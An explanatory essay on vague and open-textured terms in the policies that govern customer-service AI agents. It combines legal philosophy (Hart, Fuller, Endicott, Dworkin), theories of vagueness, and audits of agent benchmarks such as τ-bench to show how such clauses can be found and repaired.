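# Open-textured terms such as "reasonable effort" and "appropriate" in the policies of customer-service AI agents

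## How open-textured terms work in a customer-service policy

A customer-service agent is a language model that talks with a company's customers and can act for them through tools, for example by issuing a refund or cancelling an order. Large vendors now sell such agents as standard products. Amazon Web Services added three capabilities to its customer service range in late 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). A company governs its agent with a written policy that sets out what the agent must, may and must not do.

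Many policies contain terms such as "reasonable effort", "appropriate" and "unused condition". These terms are open-textured, which means it is clear whether they apply in familiar cases but unclear in some others, present or future. A kettle still sealed in its box is in unused condition, and one with six months of limescale is not. A kettle that the customer boiled once to test it could be classified either way. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the clear cases the core of a term and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

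### From a clause to a refund

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools, and instructions, according to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. The policy is part of the instructions, and companies usually put it in the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the customer's first message. A tool is a function in the company's software that the model calls by giving its name and a few values.

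*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline, and publishes both policies in full. In the shop, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a $54.04 water bottle. The agent must first identify her by her email address or by her name and zip code. It looks up the order and checks that its status is "delivered". It then lists the details of the return, waits for an explicit yes, and calls the return tool with the order number, the items, and the payment method for the refund. The tool changes the order's status to "return requested", and the customer gets an email on how to send the bottle back.

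Those three values don't describe the bottle's condition. If the shop accepted only unused goods, the model would have to decide from the policy and the conversation whether the bottle counted as unused before calling the tool. The tool would run the same way whatever the model decided.

The tools' code enforces some limits. The shop's exchange tool returns an error if the order has not arrived, if the replacement is out of stock, or if a gift card cannot cover the price difference. The airline's designers left more to the agent. Its policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and after that only under listed conditions, followed by the warning "The API does not check these for the agent" (the API is the interface through which the agent calls its tools). A cancellation therefore goes through even if the agent misapplies the rules.

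### What a program can check

The airline's designers could have put the 24-hour limit into code, but some other clauses can't be coded this way. Amazon accepts most returns "within 30 days of delivery" if the items are in "original or unused condition". A program can check the first condition by subtracting the delivery date from today's date and comparing the result with 30, but there is no such calculation for the second.

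The clause is hard to apply partly because an agent in a chat window cannot see the item. Photographs would help. But suppose a customer wore a pair of shoes on the carpet for an afternoon to test the size, admits it, and sends sharp pictures of the soles. The agent now knows every relevant fact, and the clause still does not determine whether the shoes are unused. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios built on this return policy, uses the same phrase as its opening example and notes that the policy nowhere defines it. Amazon may also charge up to half the price of an item with "obvious signs of use", so one could defend a full refund for the shoes, a reduced one, or none.

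The same page contains other such terms. A customer with an "unusually high return rate" may have to pay for shipping, and the whole service is for "reasonable use". But Amazon defines one loose phrase, "heavy and/or bulky", by measurements. It covers items that weigh 50 pounds or more, have a longest side over 59 inches, or have a girth over 130 inches, where girth = length + 2 × (width + height). A box 50 inches long, 25 wide and 20 high has a girth of 50 + 2 × 45 = 140 inches, which is over the limit.

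That "or" is an interpretation, since the policy lists the three conditions with neither "or" nor "and" between them. If the box weighs ten pounds, it is bulky on the natural reading but not on the reading that requires all three conditions. The list is ambiguous because it has two distinct readings, each of them precise. "Unused" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases and no sharp boundary. Adding one word to the list would remove the ambiguity, but no single word would settle whether the shoes are unused. Much of the research on agents does not distinguish ambiguity from vagueness. Borkakoty and colleagues use "policy ambiguity" for any statement that permits more than one valid interpretation, and count vagueness as one of its types.

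Even a clause that contains a number can leave small details undefined. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits a later version of the simulated airline's policy and flags the phrase "within the last 24 hrs", which does not specify whether exactly 24 hours counts or when the period starts. A programmer who codes the clause has to settle both points, and the code then applies the same answers to every case.

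A clause can be too hard for a simple program to check without being open-textured. For example, the airline's agent must obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, estimate that about two thirds of the requirements in the airline policy are procedural in this way, concerning consent, summaries, prior look-ups and the order of steps. A check limited to the tool call cannot establish whether the customer said yes, so the researchers had a second language model read the conversation before each change to the records. When they hid the dialogue from this model, it approved no changes in the 104 runs where the task required one. The dialogue usually makes it clear whether the customer agreed, whereas the question about the shoes remains open even after reading everything.

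Lawyers describe the contrast in Amazon's sentence as one between rules and standards. A rule fixes its conditions in advance ("within 30 days"), while a standard leaves them to judgment when it is applied ("within a reasonable time").

### Why companies write standards

The most obvious reason to use an open-textured term is cost. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) asks why commercial contracts so often use phrases like "best efforts" when economists had predicted that parties would avoid them. A precise contract is expensive to write because the parties must imagine future situations, work out the right outcome for each and write it all down. A vague term leaves that work to the court that hears a dispute. In the paper's example, if a contract says a widget must weigh ten pounds, the court only has to decide whose evidence about the weight to believe.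 If the contract says the widget must be "merchantable", the court first has to decide which measurable facts, including weight, bear on merchantability and how much each one counts. That is harder, but the parties pay for it only in the situation that arises, and not at all if they settle.

The argument carries over to customer service with two changes. First, a contract may never reach a court, while an agent in a large shop may meet the same clause hundreds of times a day, so postponing the work of defining a term saves less. Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. The more often a clause comes up, the stronger the case for defining its terms in advance. Second, a court hears evidence from both sides before it interprets a term, whereas an agent interprets it alone, in the middle of a conversation,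 on behalf of one of the parties.

Companies also want discretion. Amazon does not publish the return rate it considers unusually high, and a published figure would show customers exactly how much they could return without reaching it. Discretion can also favour the customer, as when an employee waives a fee for someone who has had a bad week. Companies do not always reserve such decisions for people. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of "nuanced judgment" and recommends agents for such work, saying that conventional rule-based automation handles it badly.

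The last reason is that companies wrote many of these policies for human staff, before they had agents. Cao argues that policies for employees are adequate in typical cases but can be ambiguous at decision boundaries, where employees rely on "institutional context and supervisory access". A new clerk who is unsure about the carpet-worn shoes can ask a colleague. Borkakoty and colleagues list the safeguards that organisations have built up around such decisions: frontline discretion, escalation procedures, audits and precedent. An agent may receive the same document with none of these safeguards. OpenAI advises developers to start from existing operating procedures, support scripts and policy documents, and supplies a sample prompt that developers can use to have a model convert a help-centre article into numbered instructions. The prompt includes the instruction "Ensure that there is no ambiguity".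 A model can break an article into clearer steps, but if the article contains "unused condition" without a definition, the model must either copy the phrase or make up a definition that nobody at the company chose.

Agents can often transfer a conversation to a person, but under the policies that Yao and colleagues wrote, this is a poor substitute for asking a supervisor. The agent must transfer a customer if, and only if, the request falls outside "the scope of your actions". Cancelling an order is within that scope even when the grounds are doubtful, so a literal reading rules out a transfer in the very cases where a clerk would have asked a supervisor. Cao also flagged the airline's version of this clause as unclear, because a request that the agent "cannot" handle might be one that the tools do not support or one that the policy forbids. A transfer also hands over the whole conversation,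 even when a clerk would only have needed to ask a supervisor one question.

A company that wants an agent to apply an open-textured term more predictably has three main options. It can replace the term with a numeric threshold, such as "at least two attempts over 24 hours". It can define the term with a list of examples, each marked as complying or not, for the agent to compare with the new case. Or it can have a language model, called a judge model, decide whether the conduct meets the term, either before the agent acts or when someone later scores its record.

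### An invented clause and six cases

One clause, invented for the purpose, will serve to compare these methods:

> Before cancelling an order for failed payment, the agent must make a reasonable effort to reach the customer.

Its purpose is to give customers a chance to fix the payment before they lose the order, without making the shop hold the goods indefinitely. The invented shop's cancellation tool checks only that the payment failed and that the order has not shipped, so it would run in all six cases below.

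| Case | What the agent did before cancelling | Reasonable effort? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent two emails and made a call over 48 hours | Yes |
| 2 | Sent one email, got no answer, cancelled an hour later | No |
| 3 | Made three calls within ten minutes | No |
| 4 | Sent two emails to an address known to bounce | No |
| 5 | Sent one message, which the customer answered | Yes |
| 6 | Sent two emails over six hours about a $900 order | Borderline |

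The number of attempts does not determine whether an effort is reasonable. Three attempts are enough when they are spread over two days and two channels. Three calls in ten minutes are not enough, because a customer who is in a meeting during the first call is still there for the third. One message is enough if the customer replies, but one email with only an hour to respond is not. The emails in case 4 do not count because the agent knew they could not arrive.

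In Case 6 the agent also sent two emails, this time to a working address and six hours apart. Many people would call that enough for a $15 order. But this order is for $900, so the customer has more to lose, and they could have been at work or asleep for all six hours. The agent also never tried to phone. On the other hand, it did try twice to reach the customer, and the shop cannot set aside expensive stock for everyone whose card fails. The system's log can record the times, channel, address and price, but two experienced supervisors who read the full log could still reach opposite decisions without either misreading the clause.

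Another clause in the invented policy says that the agent "may offer appropriate compensation". Suppose the customer in case 2 complains that her order disappeared an hour after an email she had not yet opened. "May" lets the agent decide whether to offer anything, and "appropriate" leaves the amount and form open. Either a $10 voucher or free delivery on a new order could be appropriate, but a $5,000 voucher could not. A clause in the policy of Yao and colleagues' simulated airline leaves open only whether to offer compensation. When an eligible passenger on a delayed flight complains, asks for compensation and changes or cancels the booking, the agent can offer a certificate for exactly $50 per passenger, so a family of four gets $200 or nothing. Whether an effort is reasonable is a yes-or-no question, with only one right answer in five of the six cases. "Appropriate compensation" allows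 several right answers even in an ordinary case, within a range whose limits are vague.

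## Why these terms have no fixed range of application

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued that no definition of an empirical term, one for things in the observable world, covers every possible case. If he is right, a company can't end all disputes over "reasonable effort" or "unused condition" by defining them better. Hart borrowed Waismann's phrase "open texture" for law, and legal philosophers have disagreed ever since about why definitions leave gaps and whether a doubtful case can still have a right answer.

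### Gaps in every definition

Waismann had belonged to the Vienna Circle, which tried to tie the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it. He attacked a crude form of that view in his paper *Verifiability*. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote the paper's first example in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Someone says there is a cat next door, and a doubter goes to look, sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr. That would normally settle the matter. But if the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, the doubter would not know whether to call it an extraordinary cat or a new species. English speakers' past use of the word "cat" would not decide the question.

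Waismann's other example was gold, which chemists could identify by its spectral lines. He asked what we should say about a substance that passed every test for gold but also gave off a new kind of radiation. He answered the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might. A definition of gold distinguishes it from the metals and alloys that people have needed to tell apart from it, but leaves open the cases that nobody has needed to decide.

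*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022) explains that a complete definition of an empirical term would require a complete description of the situations in which people might use it. More patience would not make such a description possible, because someone can always add another detail to the description of a real thing. In mathematics, by contrast, a rule that generates the natural numbers one after another fully determines what counts as a natural number.

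Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because their use already fluctuates. "Gold" is not vague in actual use, but an unforeseen discovery could make it so, so he described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. More accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. For instance, Shapiro and Roberts suggest that we could agree to call a man tall if and only if he measures at least 1.835 metres. That would remove the familiar borderline cases, but doubts that nobody has thought of yet could still arise.

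Even a precisely worded rule can leave doubt about how it applies. An Ontario hunting regulation prohibited taking a bullfrog in certain areas unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. The drafters had avoided loose phrases such as "large bullfrog", but Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, easily finds cases that the number leaves open. A frog might have one tibia above the limit and one below it, or a curved tibia that measures four centimetres with a ruler and six with a tape.

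The same thing can happen to the invented clause about failed payments. Suppose the shop added a rule ten years ago that an effort is always sufficient if the customer replies. Today, a software assistant that sorts the customer's mail answers the agent's message with "Noted, thanks". Whoever wrote the rule had no reason to say whether that counts as a reply from the customer.

Some philosophers think gold was a bad example for Waismann to choose. On a view associated with Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, speakers use words like "gold" for whatever underlying nature the samples share, and leave it to scientists to find out what that is. The atomic number would then settle whether the radiating metal is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups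 them with oranges. This theory can't fix the range of "reasonable effort", because reasonable effort has no hidden nature for scientists to discover.

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann was wrong to equate open texture with the possibility of vagueness, and wrong to suppose that only definitions draw boundaries. If training and shared habits draw boundaries too, a shop's staff may apply "unused" consistently without anyone having written down how. An agent that receives only the written policy would then lack that part of the term's meaning.

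### Hart's ban on vehicles in the park

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle. Bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share some features with cars and lack others, so there are reasons both for and against calling them vehicles, and no convention settles the question. Whoever applies the rule has to decide whether they resemble a car closely enough in the respects that matter. Hart thinks this decision can be well reasoned and still be "in effect a choice". Rules of interpretation can reduce the number of such choices but cannot eliminate them, because these rules also use general words that someone has to interpret.

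Hart gives two reasons why rule-makers could not settle every case in advance even if they tried. One is ignorance of fact, since nobody can foresee every combination of circumstances. The other is indeterminacy of aim, which follows from that ignorance. When rule-makers banned cars from the park, they decided that peace and quiet mattered more than the convenience of motorists. They did not decide whether it mattered more than a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, because the question had not come up. When it does, they have to weigh the two interests for the first time, and their decision makes the aim of the rule more definite.

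Case 6, with two emails over six hours about a $900 order, is an example of this. Whoever wrote the clause had decided that a customer's chance to fix a payment was worth some delay, but had not decided how much when the goods are expensive and another buyer may be waiting. A supervisor therefore cannot settle that question by rereading the clause.

Hart's discussion of negligence comes even closer to "reasonable effort". The law requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. The aim is to ensure precautions that prevent substantial harm without sacrificing too much of anything else. Stopping to look and listen at a crossing usually requires no real sacrifice, but if the driver is taking a man who is bleeding to death to hospital, the delay may kill him. Because the possible sacrifices vary so much, lawmakers cannot say in advance which ones they would accept.

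Rule-makers can decide in advance what to forbid where a single feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else about it. Hart's example is killing, which the law can forbid with a short list of exceptions such as self-defence. A shop can likewise forbid its agent to read one customer's card number to another, since almost nothing would justify that. Contacting a customer about a failed payment is more like taking care, because what the agent ought to do can depend on the price of the order, the time of day and the channel.

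According to *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (Bix, 1991), this argument depends less on language than most readers have assumed. Waismann had to imagine gigantic cats to make his point, whereas Hart's legislators happened to be thinking of cars and could easily have thought of roller skates. Ordinary conversation also tolerates loose usage. If a friend points at a skateboard and calls it "that vehicle", the listener may find the word quaint but will understand her. The exact scope of the word becomes important when people use it to guide conduct on an indefinite number of occasions.

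Bix's main evidence is Hart's admission that officials could avoid making fresh choices. They could select a few features of the plain case, declare them necessary and sufficient, and apply the rule to everything that has them. Hart objects that this would settle future questions "in the dark" and force officials to apply the rule to cases they would rather exclude. This is an objection to a way of running a legal system, and Bix concludes that Hart gave reasons for leaving judges some discretion but did not prove from the nature of language that they must have it.

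In his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Wittgenstein and legal determinacy*, Bix made the milder claim that Hart's argument was as much about the proper way to apply rules as about language. This version fits the chapter better. Hart does call natural languages "irreducibly open-textured", but he also presents ignorance and indeterminate aims as a further reason that would hold even without the defects of language. On either version, English doesn't prevent a shop from ruling that two emails in 24 hours are always a reasonable effort. Such a rule would remove most of the doubt but lead to some bad decisions.

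### Fuller's memorial truck

Hart had first used the park rule in a 1958 article, and the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller answered it in the same journal. Fuller attacked the core, which Hart had thought uncontroversial. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies, even in a seemingly plain case, without understanding what the rule is for.

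Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks Fuller's truck was an unfortunate choice of example, because one could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Fuller's other example avoids this problem. A railway station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off late at night while waiting for a delayed train. Sleep is a bodily state and the passenger is in it, so the rule's wording covers him even though its purpose does not.

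But Schauer shows that this clarity counts against Fuller's conclusion. The examples are striking only because the words have a meaning before anyone asks about the purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies as a memorial, the rule would have raised no question, because flowers are not vehicles. People constantly understand sentences they have never seen, and they could not do so if words had meaning only on the occasion of their use.

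Schauer therefore separates two kinds of trouble. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher of Hart's generation, imagined a bird that passes every test for a goldfinch and then explodes. The language fails there because we do not know what to call the thing. With the sleeping passenger, the language works but gives a bad result, and whether an official should follow it anyway is a question about the official's powers. Hart believed that legal rules always have exceptions that nobody can list in advance, but Schauer disagrees. A legal system may accept some bad results rather than let judges or police officers rewrite a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. Hart later conceded that a legal system could define the core of a rule by its purpose instead of its language.

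Shops regularly face cases like that of the sleeping passenger, in which a rule clearly applies but enforcing it does not serve its purpose. Suppose a customer brings a sealed kettle to the returns desk on day 30, finds the desk closed because of a power cut, and comes back on day 31. Refusing the return does nothing to protect the shop from worn or outdated goods. "Within 30 days" clearly excludes this return, so a clearer definition would not help the agent, which needs to know whether it may make exceptions.

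Fuller's argument is stronger for "reasonable effort" than for "sleeping". Anyone can see that a passenger is asleep without knowing the purpose of the station's rule, but one has to know the purpose of the clause to see why the three calls in case 3 were not a reasonable effort. Schauer observes that some legal terms are so vague that they may have no clear cases if one looks only at the words. One of his examples is a Montana law that required motorists to drive at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed. The state's supreme court struck it down in 1998.

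That overstates the problem for a shop, since even a very general standard can have clear cases. Hart notes that some prices would be too high or too low on any view of a "fair rate", and the first five of the six cases are similarly clear to a reader who knows the clause's purpose. A company that gives its agent the clause without the purpose therefore leaves out some of the information that makes these cases clear.

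### A paradox about waiting

Unforeseen events and undecided aims do not account for every doubtful case. Some remain even when every fact is known and only one quantity varies. Suppose that an order costs $60, and that the agent has sent one email to a working address and received no answer. If it waits three days before cancelling, which is 4,320 minutes, it has plainly waited long enough. It also seems that a single minute can never make the difference between waiting long enough and not doing so. Let E(n) mean that a wait of n minutes is enough. Then:

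1. E(4,320) is true.
2. For every n above zero, if E(n) is true, then E(n − 1) is true.
3. Therefore E(0) is true.

After 4,260 steps, the argument implies that a 60-minute wait is long enough, although the agent in case 2 waited that long and clearly did too little. After 60 more steps, it implies that an agent may cancel as soon as it has sent the email. The argument also works in reverse. If an hour is too short and adding one minute never makes a wait long enough, then three days is too short as well.

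The sorites paradox is named after the Greek word for a heap. Eubulides of Miletus, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, invented it, and his original version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, gives a legal version adapted from Endicott. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres. Both premises look true and the reasoning looks valid, yet the conclusion is absurd. A theory of vagueness has to explain what is wrong with the argument and why it is so tempting.

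**Epistemicism** rejects the second premise. On this theory, which Timothy Williamson developed in most detail, there is an exact minute at which a wait becomes long enough, but nobody can know which one it is, so vagueness is a form of ignorance. Williamson argues that we can't know the boundary because it depends on how people use the word, and differences in usage too small for anyone to track would move it. If he is right, a shop that picks 24 hours as its interpretation of "enough" has almost certainly missed the boundary, and it will never learn by how much or in which direction. But the shop can also announce that "enough" will mean 24 hours in its policy from now on. This replaces the old boundary with a new one, so the shop can no longer be mistaken in using 24 hours.

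**Supervaluationism** holds that usage leaves a range of acceptable boundaries rather than fixing a single one. Suppose competent speakers could put the boundary anywhere between 6 and 48 hours. A statement is true if it is true wherever in that range the line is drawn, false if it is false wherever the line is drawn, and otherwise neither. "Three days are enough" is then true, "one hour is enough" is false, and "24 hours are enough" is neither. The second premise of the paradox is false because every way of drawing the line makes some minute the first sufficient one, although no particular minute is the first on all of them. A shop that picks 24 hours makes no error, since that boundary is within the range, but one that picked 30 minutes would be changing the meaning of the word.

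A closely related view, which Silk calls partial-predicate contextualism, holds that the rules of language leave "enough" undefined for the borderline waits, and that speakers may settle those cases either way to suit their purposes. On this view too, the shop is free to decide the borderline cases.

**Degree theories** replace true and false with a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that "this wait is enough" has degree 0 at 60 minutes and degree 1 at 4,320, and rises evenly in between. Each minute then adds 1/4,260, or about 0.0002. Every step of the paradox is easy to accept because it is almost completely true, but over 4,260 steps the small losses add up to a fall from 1 to 0. A wait of 24 hours has degree 1,380/4,260, or about 0.32. A shop that makes 24 hours its limit treats 1,439 minutes as too short and 1,440 as enough, although their degrees differ by only about 0.0002. Under a degree theory,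 the shop can set this limit for convenience, but it can't claim that something important happens at minute 1,440.

The even slope is an assumption, and a degree theorist would find it hard to defend 0.32 over 0.35. The supervaluationist range of 6 to 48 hours was also an assumption. The shop can't use any of the theories to choose a number, though they differ on whether its choice could be wrong.

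### Borderline cases of borderline cases

If the permissible boundaries lie between 6 and 48 hours, as assumed, then a wait of 48 hours is clearly enough and a wait one minute shorter is only a borderline case. That is as hard to believe as a sharp boundary for "enough", and the paradox can be restated just as convincingly with "clearly enough" in place of "enough". Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that "clear case" and "borderline case" are themselves vague. It also affects degree theories, which need an exact minute at which the degree first reaches 1. Epistemicists avoid the difficulty by accepting sharp boundaries everywhere, which most people find the hardest part of the theory to believe.

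Endicott suggests that philosophers have reason not to look for a solution to the paradox. A solution apparently has to put a sharp boundary somewhere, and we call a word vague because it has none. He would not even say that the location of the boundary is indeterminate, because talk of a location is misleading.

He supports this with an argument from voting theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Endicott uses the theorem to argue that if the speakers of a language jointly chose a word's boundary through the way each of them uses it, their choice could not give the boundary a precise location.

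Endicott offers what he calls the similarity model in place of boundaries. A vague word applies to things sufficiently similar to its paradigms, the cases anyone would use to explain it. He admits that this is hardly a model and not a theory, since it does not explain in general how similar is similar enough. That depends on a judgment of value, which varies with what is at stake.

Case 1 can serve as a standard example of reasonable effort. Both it and case 6 involve two emails to a working address, but case 6 has no phone call, a shorter wait and an expensive order. Measuring these differences will not show whether the two cases are similar enough. A supervisor has to decide that by weighing the customer's loss against the cost to the shop of holding the goods. Hart describes a similar decision at the park gate, where a person must judge which resemblances are relevant and how much resemblance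 is enough.

The model explains why two careful supervisors may disagree about case 6. It gives no procedure for deciding the case, which may disappoint someone who wants an agent to behave predictably. Because of higher-order vagueness, a team that sorts its past conversations into clear and borderline ones, so that only the borderline ones go to a person, will also disagree about the sorting.

### Whether there is still a right answer

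Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that the law can still determine the right decision when the meaning of its words does not. Judges can also draw on principles, precedents and the purpose of the legislation. In his view, the right decision follows from the interpretation that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Two judges may disagree about which interpretation that is, but their disagreement does not show that neither is right.

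One of Dworkin's favourite examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. As Schauer recounts, both the majority and the dissent thought that the statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him inherit. Dworkin took the case as evidence that principles, such as that nobody should profit from their own wrong, are part of the law and can settle questions that the text does not.

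For the shop, this means that case 6 could have a right answer even if "reasonable effort" has no fixed range of application. Suppose that another part of the policy requires a phone call before the agent changes the delivery address on any order above $500. The shop evidently thinks that expensive orders call for contact through a second channel. This is a good reason to decide that two emails were not enough for a $900 order, and the supervisor who overlooked it was mistaken. Reading the entire policy may settle many cases that seem open under a single clause.

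Endicott objects that the additional materials are vague too. In a hypothetical row of agents, each handles an identical $900 order with the same two emails and a phone call, but waits one minute less than the agent before it. The first waits a week and the last does not wait at all. If every case has a right answer, then somewhere in the row one agent complies with the policy under its best interpretation and the next does not. It is hard to see what principle could justify that, since no sensible account of fairness to customers depends on one minute.

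A closing rule, for example that an effort counts as reasonable only if it is clearly reasonable, does not remove the vagueness, because "clearly" has borderline cases of its own (higher-order vagueness). Endicott concludes that judges sometimes cannot decide a case by giving effect to the law, and cannot always treat like cases alike. They must still resolve the dispute, which he regards as a separate and important duty.

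Dworkin's claim is plausible when different kinds of considerations conflict, because a principle elsewhere in the policy may show which should prevail. It is much less plausible for a continuous scale such as waiting time, where someone has to set any exact cut-off.

Silk argues that theories of vagueness settle much less in law than legal philosophers have thought, so a company may not need to find out first which theory is true. He discusses an argument by Scott Soames about the park rule. In one version of the story the lawmakers want to reduce pollution, and in another they want to reduce overcrowding on the paths. A judge must decide whether the rule covers skateboards, which take up space but do not pollute. Soames thinks the judge should be able to decide the two versions differently, and that lawmakers use vague words partly to make this possible. Soames argues that epistemicism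 cannot allow this, because if "vehicle" already has an exact boundary, a judge who is faithful to the law must guess which side skateboards probably fall on, and the guess will be the same in both versions.

Silk replies that epistemicists take the boundary to depend on how people use the word, and that lawmakers' purpose in using it can be one of the relevant facts. Evidence about their purpose is then also evidence about the boundary, so the judge may decide the two versions differently after all. He adds that an epistemicist can accept a legal norm that permits judges to go either way in borderline cases, and that someone who thinks vague words have no exact boundary can accept a norm that forbids judges to rely on their own moral views in such cases. What an official may do when a word's meaning gives no usable guidance is therefore a separate question from what the word means.

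Silk's examples show that the theories are compatible with many legal arrangements, which is enough to defeat the arguments he discusses. Other parts of the study of vagueness may still have practical consequences, as the warning about sorting cases into clear and borderline ones suggests. But his point holds for the shop's choice. A customer who loses a $900 order after six hours will find the decision just as arbitrary whether the boundary of "reasonable" is unknowable or does not exist. Either way, officials need to know which considerations they may rely on. For the shop's agent, these might include the price of the order, when it sent the emails, and how soon another buyer is likely to want the goods. No theory of vagueness supplies that list, so someone at the company has to write it or leave the choice to the agent.

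## Finding the open terms and working out what each leaves undecided

A text search finds open-textured terms such as "reasonable" and "appropriate", but it misses terms that seem precise until they are applied to a particular customer. For example, the airline policy in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, allows a passenger to cancel if "it is a business flight". The policy does not settle whether a passenger who booked in economy and later paid to upgrade to business class may cancel.

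### Reading the policy clause by clause

Cao found this gap with a two-stage audit. In the first stage the auditor reads the policy before looking at any agent's record, and applies four tests to each clause:

- Scope: does the clause cover this situation, or is it silent?
- Boundary: does it cover unusual values and replies, such as a change that costs nothing or a customer who declines an offer?
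- Composition: when several clauses apply at once, is it clear how they fit together?
- Assumption: does it depend on something the writer took for granted?

A clause that fails any of the tests becomes a candidate. Cao used generative AI to suggest candidates but left the final classification to human judgment. Similarly, Borkakoty and colleagues had GPT-4.1 list the ambiguities in Amazon's return policy, and two human experts then checked each one against the text, with an agreement rate of about 85%.

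Cao sorts the gaps into five categories.

| Category | Meaning | Example from the airline policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scope gap | The policy is silent on the whole situation | Whether a passenger who may not change a ticket can cancel it and book another |
| Silent on an edge | A clause covers the topic but omits a boundary condition | Whether a change with no price difference still needs a payment method |
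| Conflicting clauses | Two clear rules give contradictory guidance | Whether "health or weather" limits who may cancel or only who gets a refund |
| Implicit precondition | A rule depends on a concept that the policy never defines | When the period in "within the last 24 hrs" starts |
| Compositional ambiguity | Each rule is clear alone, but the policy does not specify whether they work in sequence | Whether a basic economy passenger can upgrade and then change flights |

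The catalogue lists "business flight" and "other reasons" for cancellation as scope gaps because the policy does not explain what qualifies. The reason can decide the case, since an insured passenger may cancel only if the insurance covers that reason. If a passenger wants to cancel because her father is in hospital, the reason concerns health but not her own, and the agent has to decide whether it qualifies.

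### Checking the agents' records

The second stage starts from tasks that agents failed. Cao collected 1,968 runs by three language models and compared them with the benchmark's answer key, which lists the actions its designers treat as correct. A failure counts as evidence of a gap only if the agent relied on a specific clause, the clause is ambiguous or doesn't address the situation, and a competent human employee could have defended the same decision. These conditions exclude failures where the agent made a procedural mistake or the simulated customer departed from the script.

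One task that involves these terms concerns a gold member named Noah Muller, who complains about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". On a strict reading, Muller must change or cancel his booking first, but on a lenient reading, "after" only describes the usual order of events. The answer key lists a $50 certificate with no change to the booking, so an agent that refuses him fails the task even though its reading is defensible.

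The lenient reading is strained, because the same sentence requires that the customer "wants to change or cancel". The benchmark's maintainers later removed the certificate from the key. Cao takes the reversal as evidence that the clause is ambiguous, though it could also mean the first key was wrong. The test of what a competent employee could defend is itself open-textured, and Cao acknowledges that it involves subjective judgment.

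Other failures come from errors in the key rather than ambiguity in the policy. In another task, the key requires the agent to modify a basic economy booking, which the policy forbids, and to cancel bookings that meet none of the four conditions for cancellation. No interpretation of "business flight" or any other phrase supports those actions. Cao calls this an annotation conflict. It is fixed by correcting the key, whereas a clause with several defensible readings needs a clearer policy or a key that accepts more than one answer.

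A shop can run into the same problem when it collects past decisions to guide its agent. If a supervisor once approved case 3, with its three calls in ten minutes, the approval was a mistake. It doesn't show that "reasonable effort" could mean three quick calls, and rewriting the clause to fit it would make the policy worse.

Reading the policies turned up all 17 gaps in the catalogue, 15 for the airline and two for the shop. The records confirmed only five, mostly because no test task raised the others. "Business flight" and "other reasons" are among the untested ones. A company that looks for open terms only in its complaints will miss those that no customer has yet run into.

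Some gaps are less urgent because the software keeps the agent from acting on them. The simulated shop's policy allows the agent to call the exchange tool "once per order", without specifying whether a failed attempt counts. After a successful call, the order's status changes and the tools reject further changes, so the agent can't act on the more generous reading. Neither of the simulated shop's gaps caused a failure. Cao suggests that gaps cause trouble when a policy is too complex for the tools to enforce, but a comparison of two domains cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of weak enforcement. In the invented shop, the cancellation tool doesn't check what effort was made to reach the customer, so the clause about failed payments should be among the first an auditor reviews.

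### Four kinds of gap and their repairs

Cao's categories describe where a gap comes from, but that does not always show how to repair it. "Within the last 24 hrs" counts as an implicit precondition, and "reasonable effort" would too, since the policy never defines it. One sentence can repair the time limit, for example by allowing cancellation if no more than 24 hours have passed since the passenger paid, but no such sentence would settle every case of reasonable effort.

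For choosing a repair, it is more useful to ask whether the gap is a matter of vagueness, ambiguity, silence or conflict. Borkakoty and colleagues distinguish five types of gap, and these cover three of the four:

- Their "vagueness" is the ordinary kind, as in "unused condition".
- Their "coordination ambiguity" and "semantic ambiguity" are both ambiguity in the strict sense. The first comes from words like "and" and "or" or from the structure of a list, and the second from a phrase that has more than one meaning in its context.
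- Their "incompleteness" and "missing condition" are forms of silence. Amazon makes an exception for "certain Luxury Stores items" without identifying them. It also tells customers not to put items from different orders in one return, but not what happens if they do.

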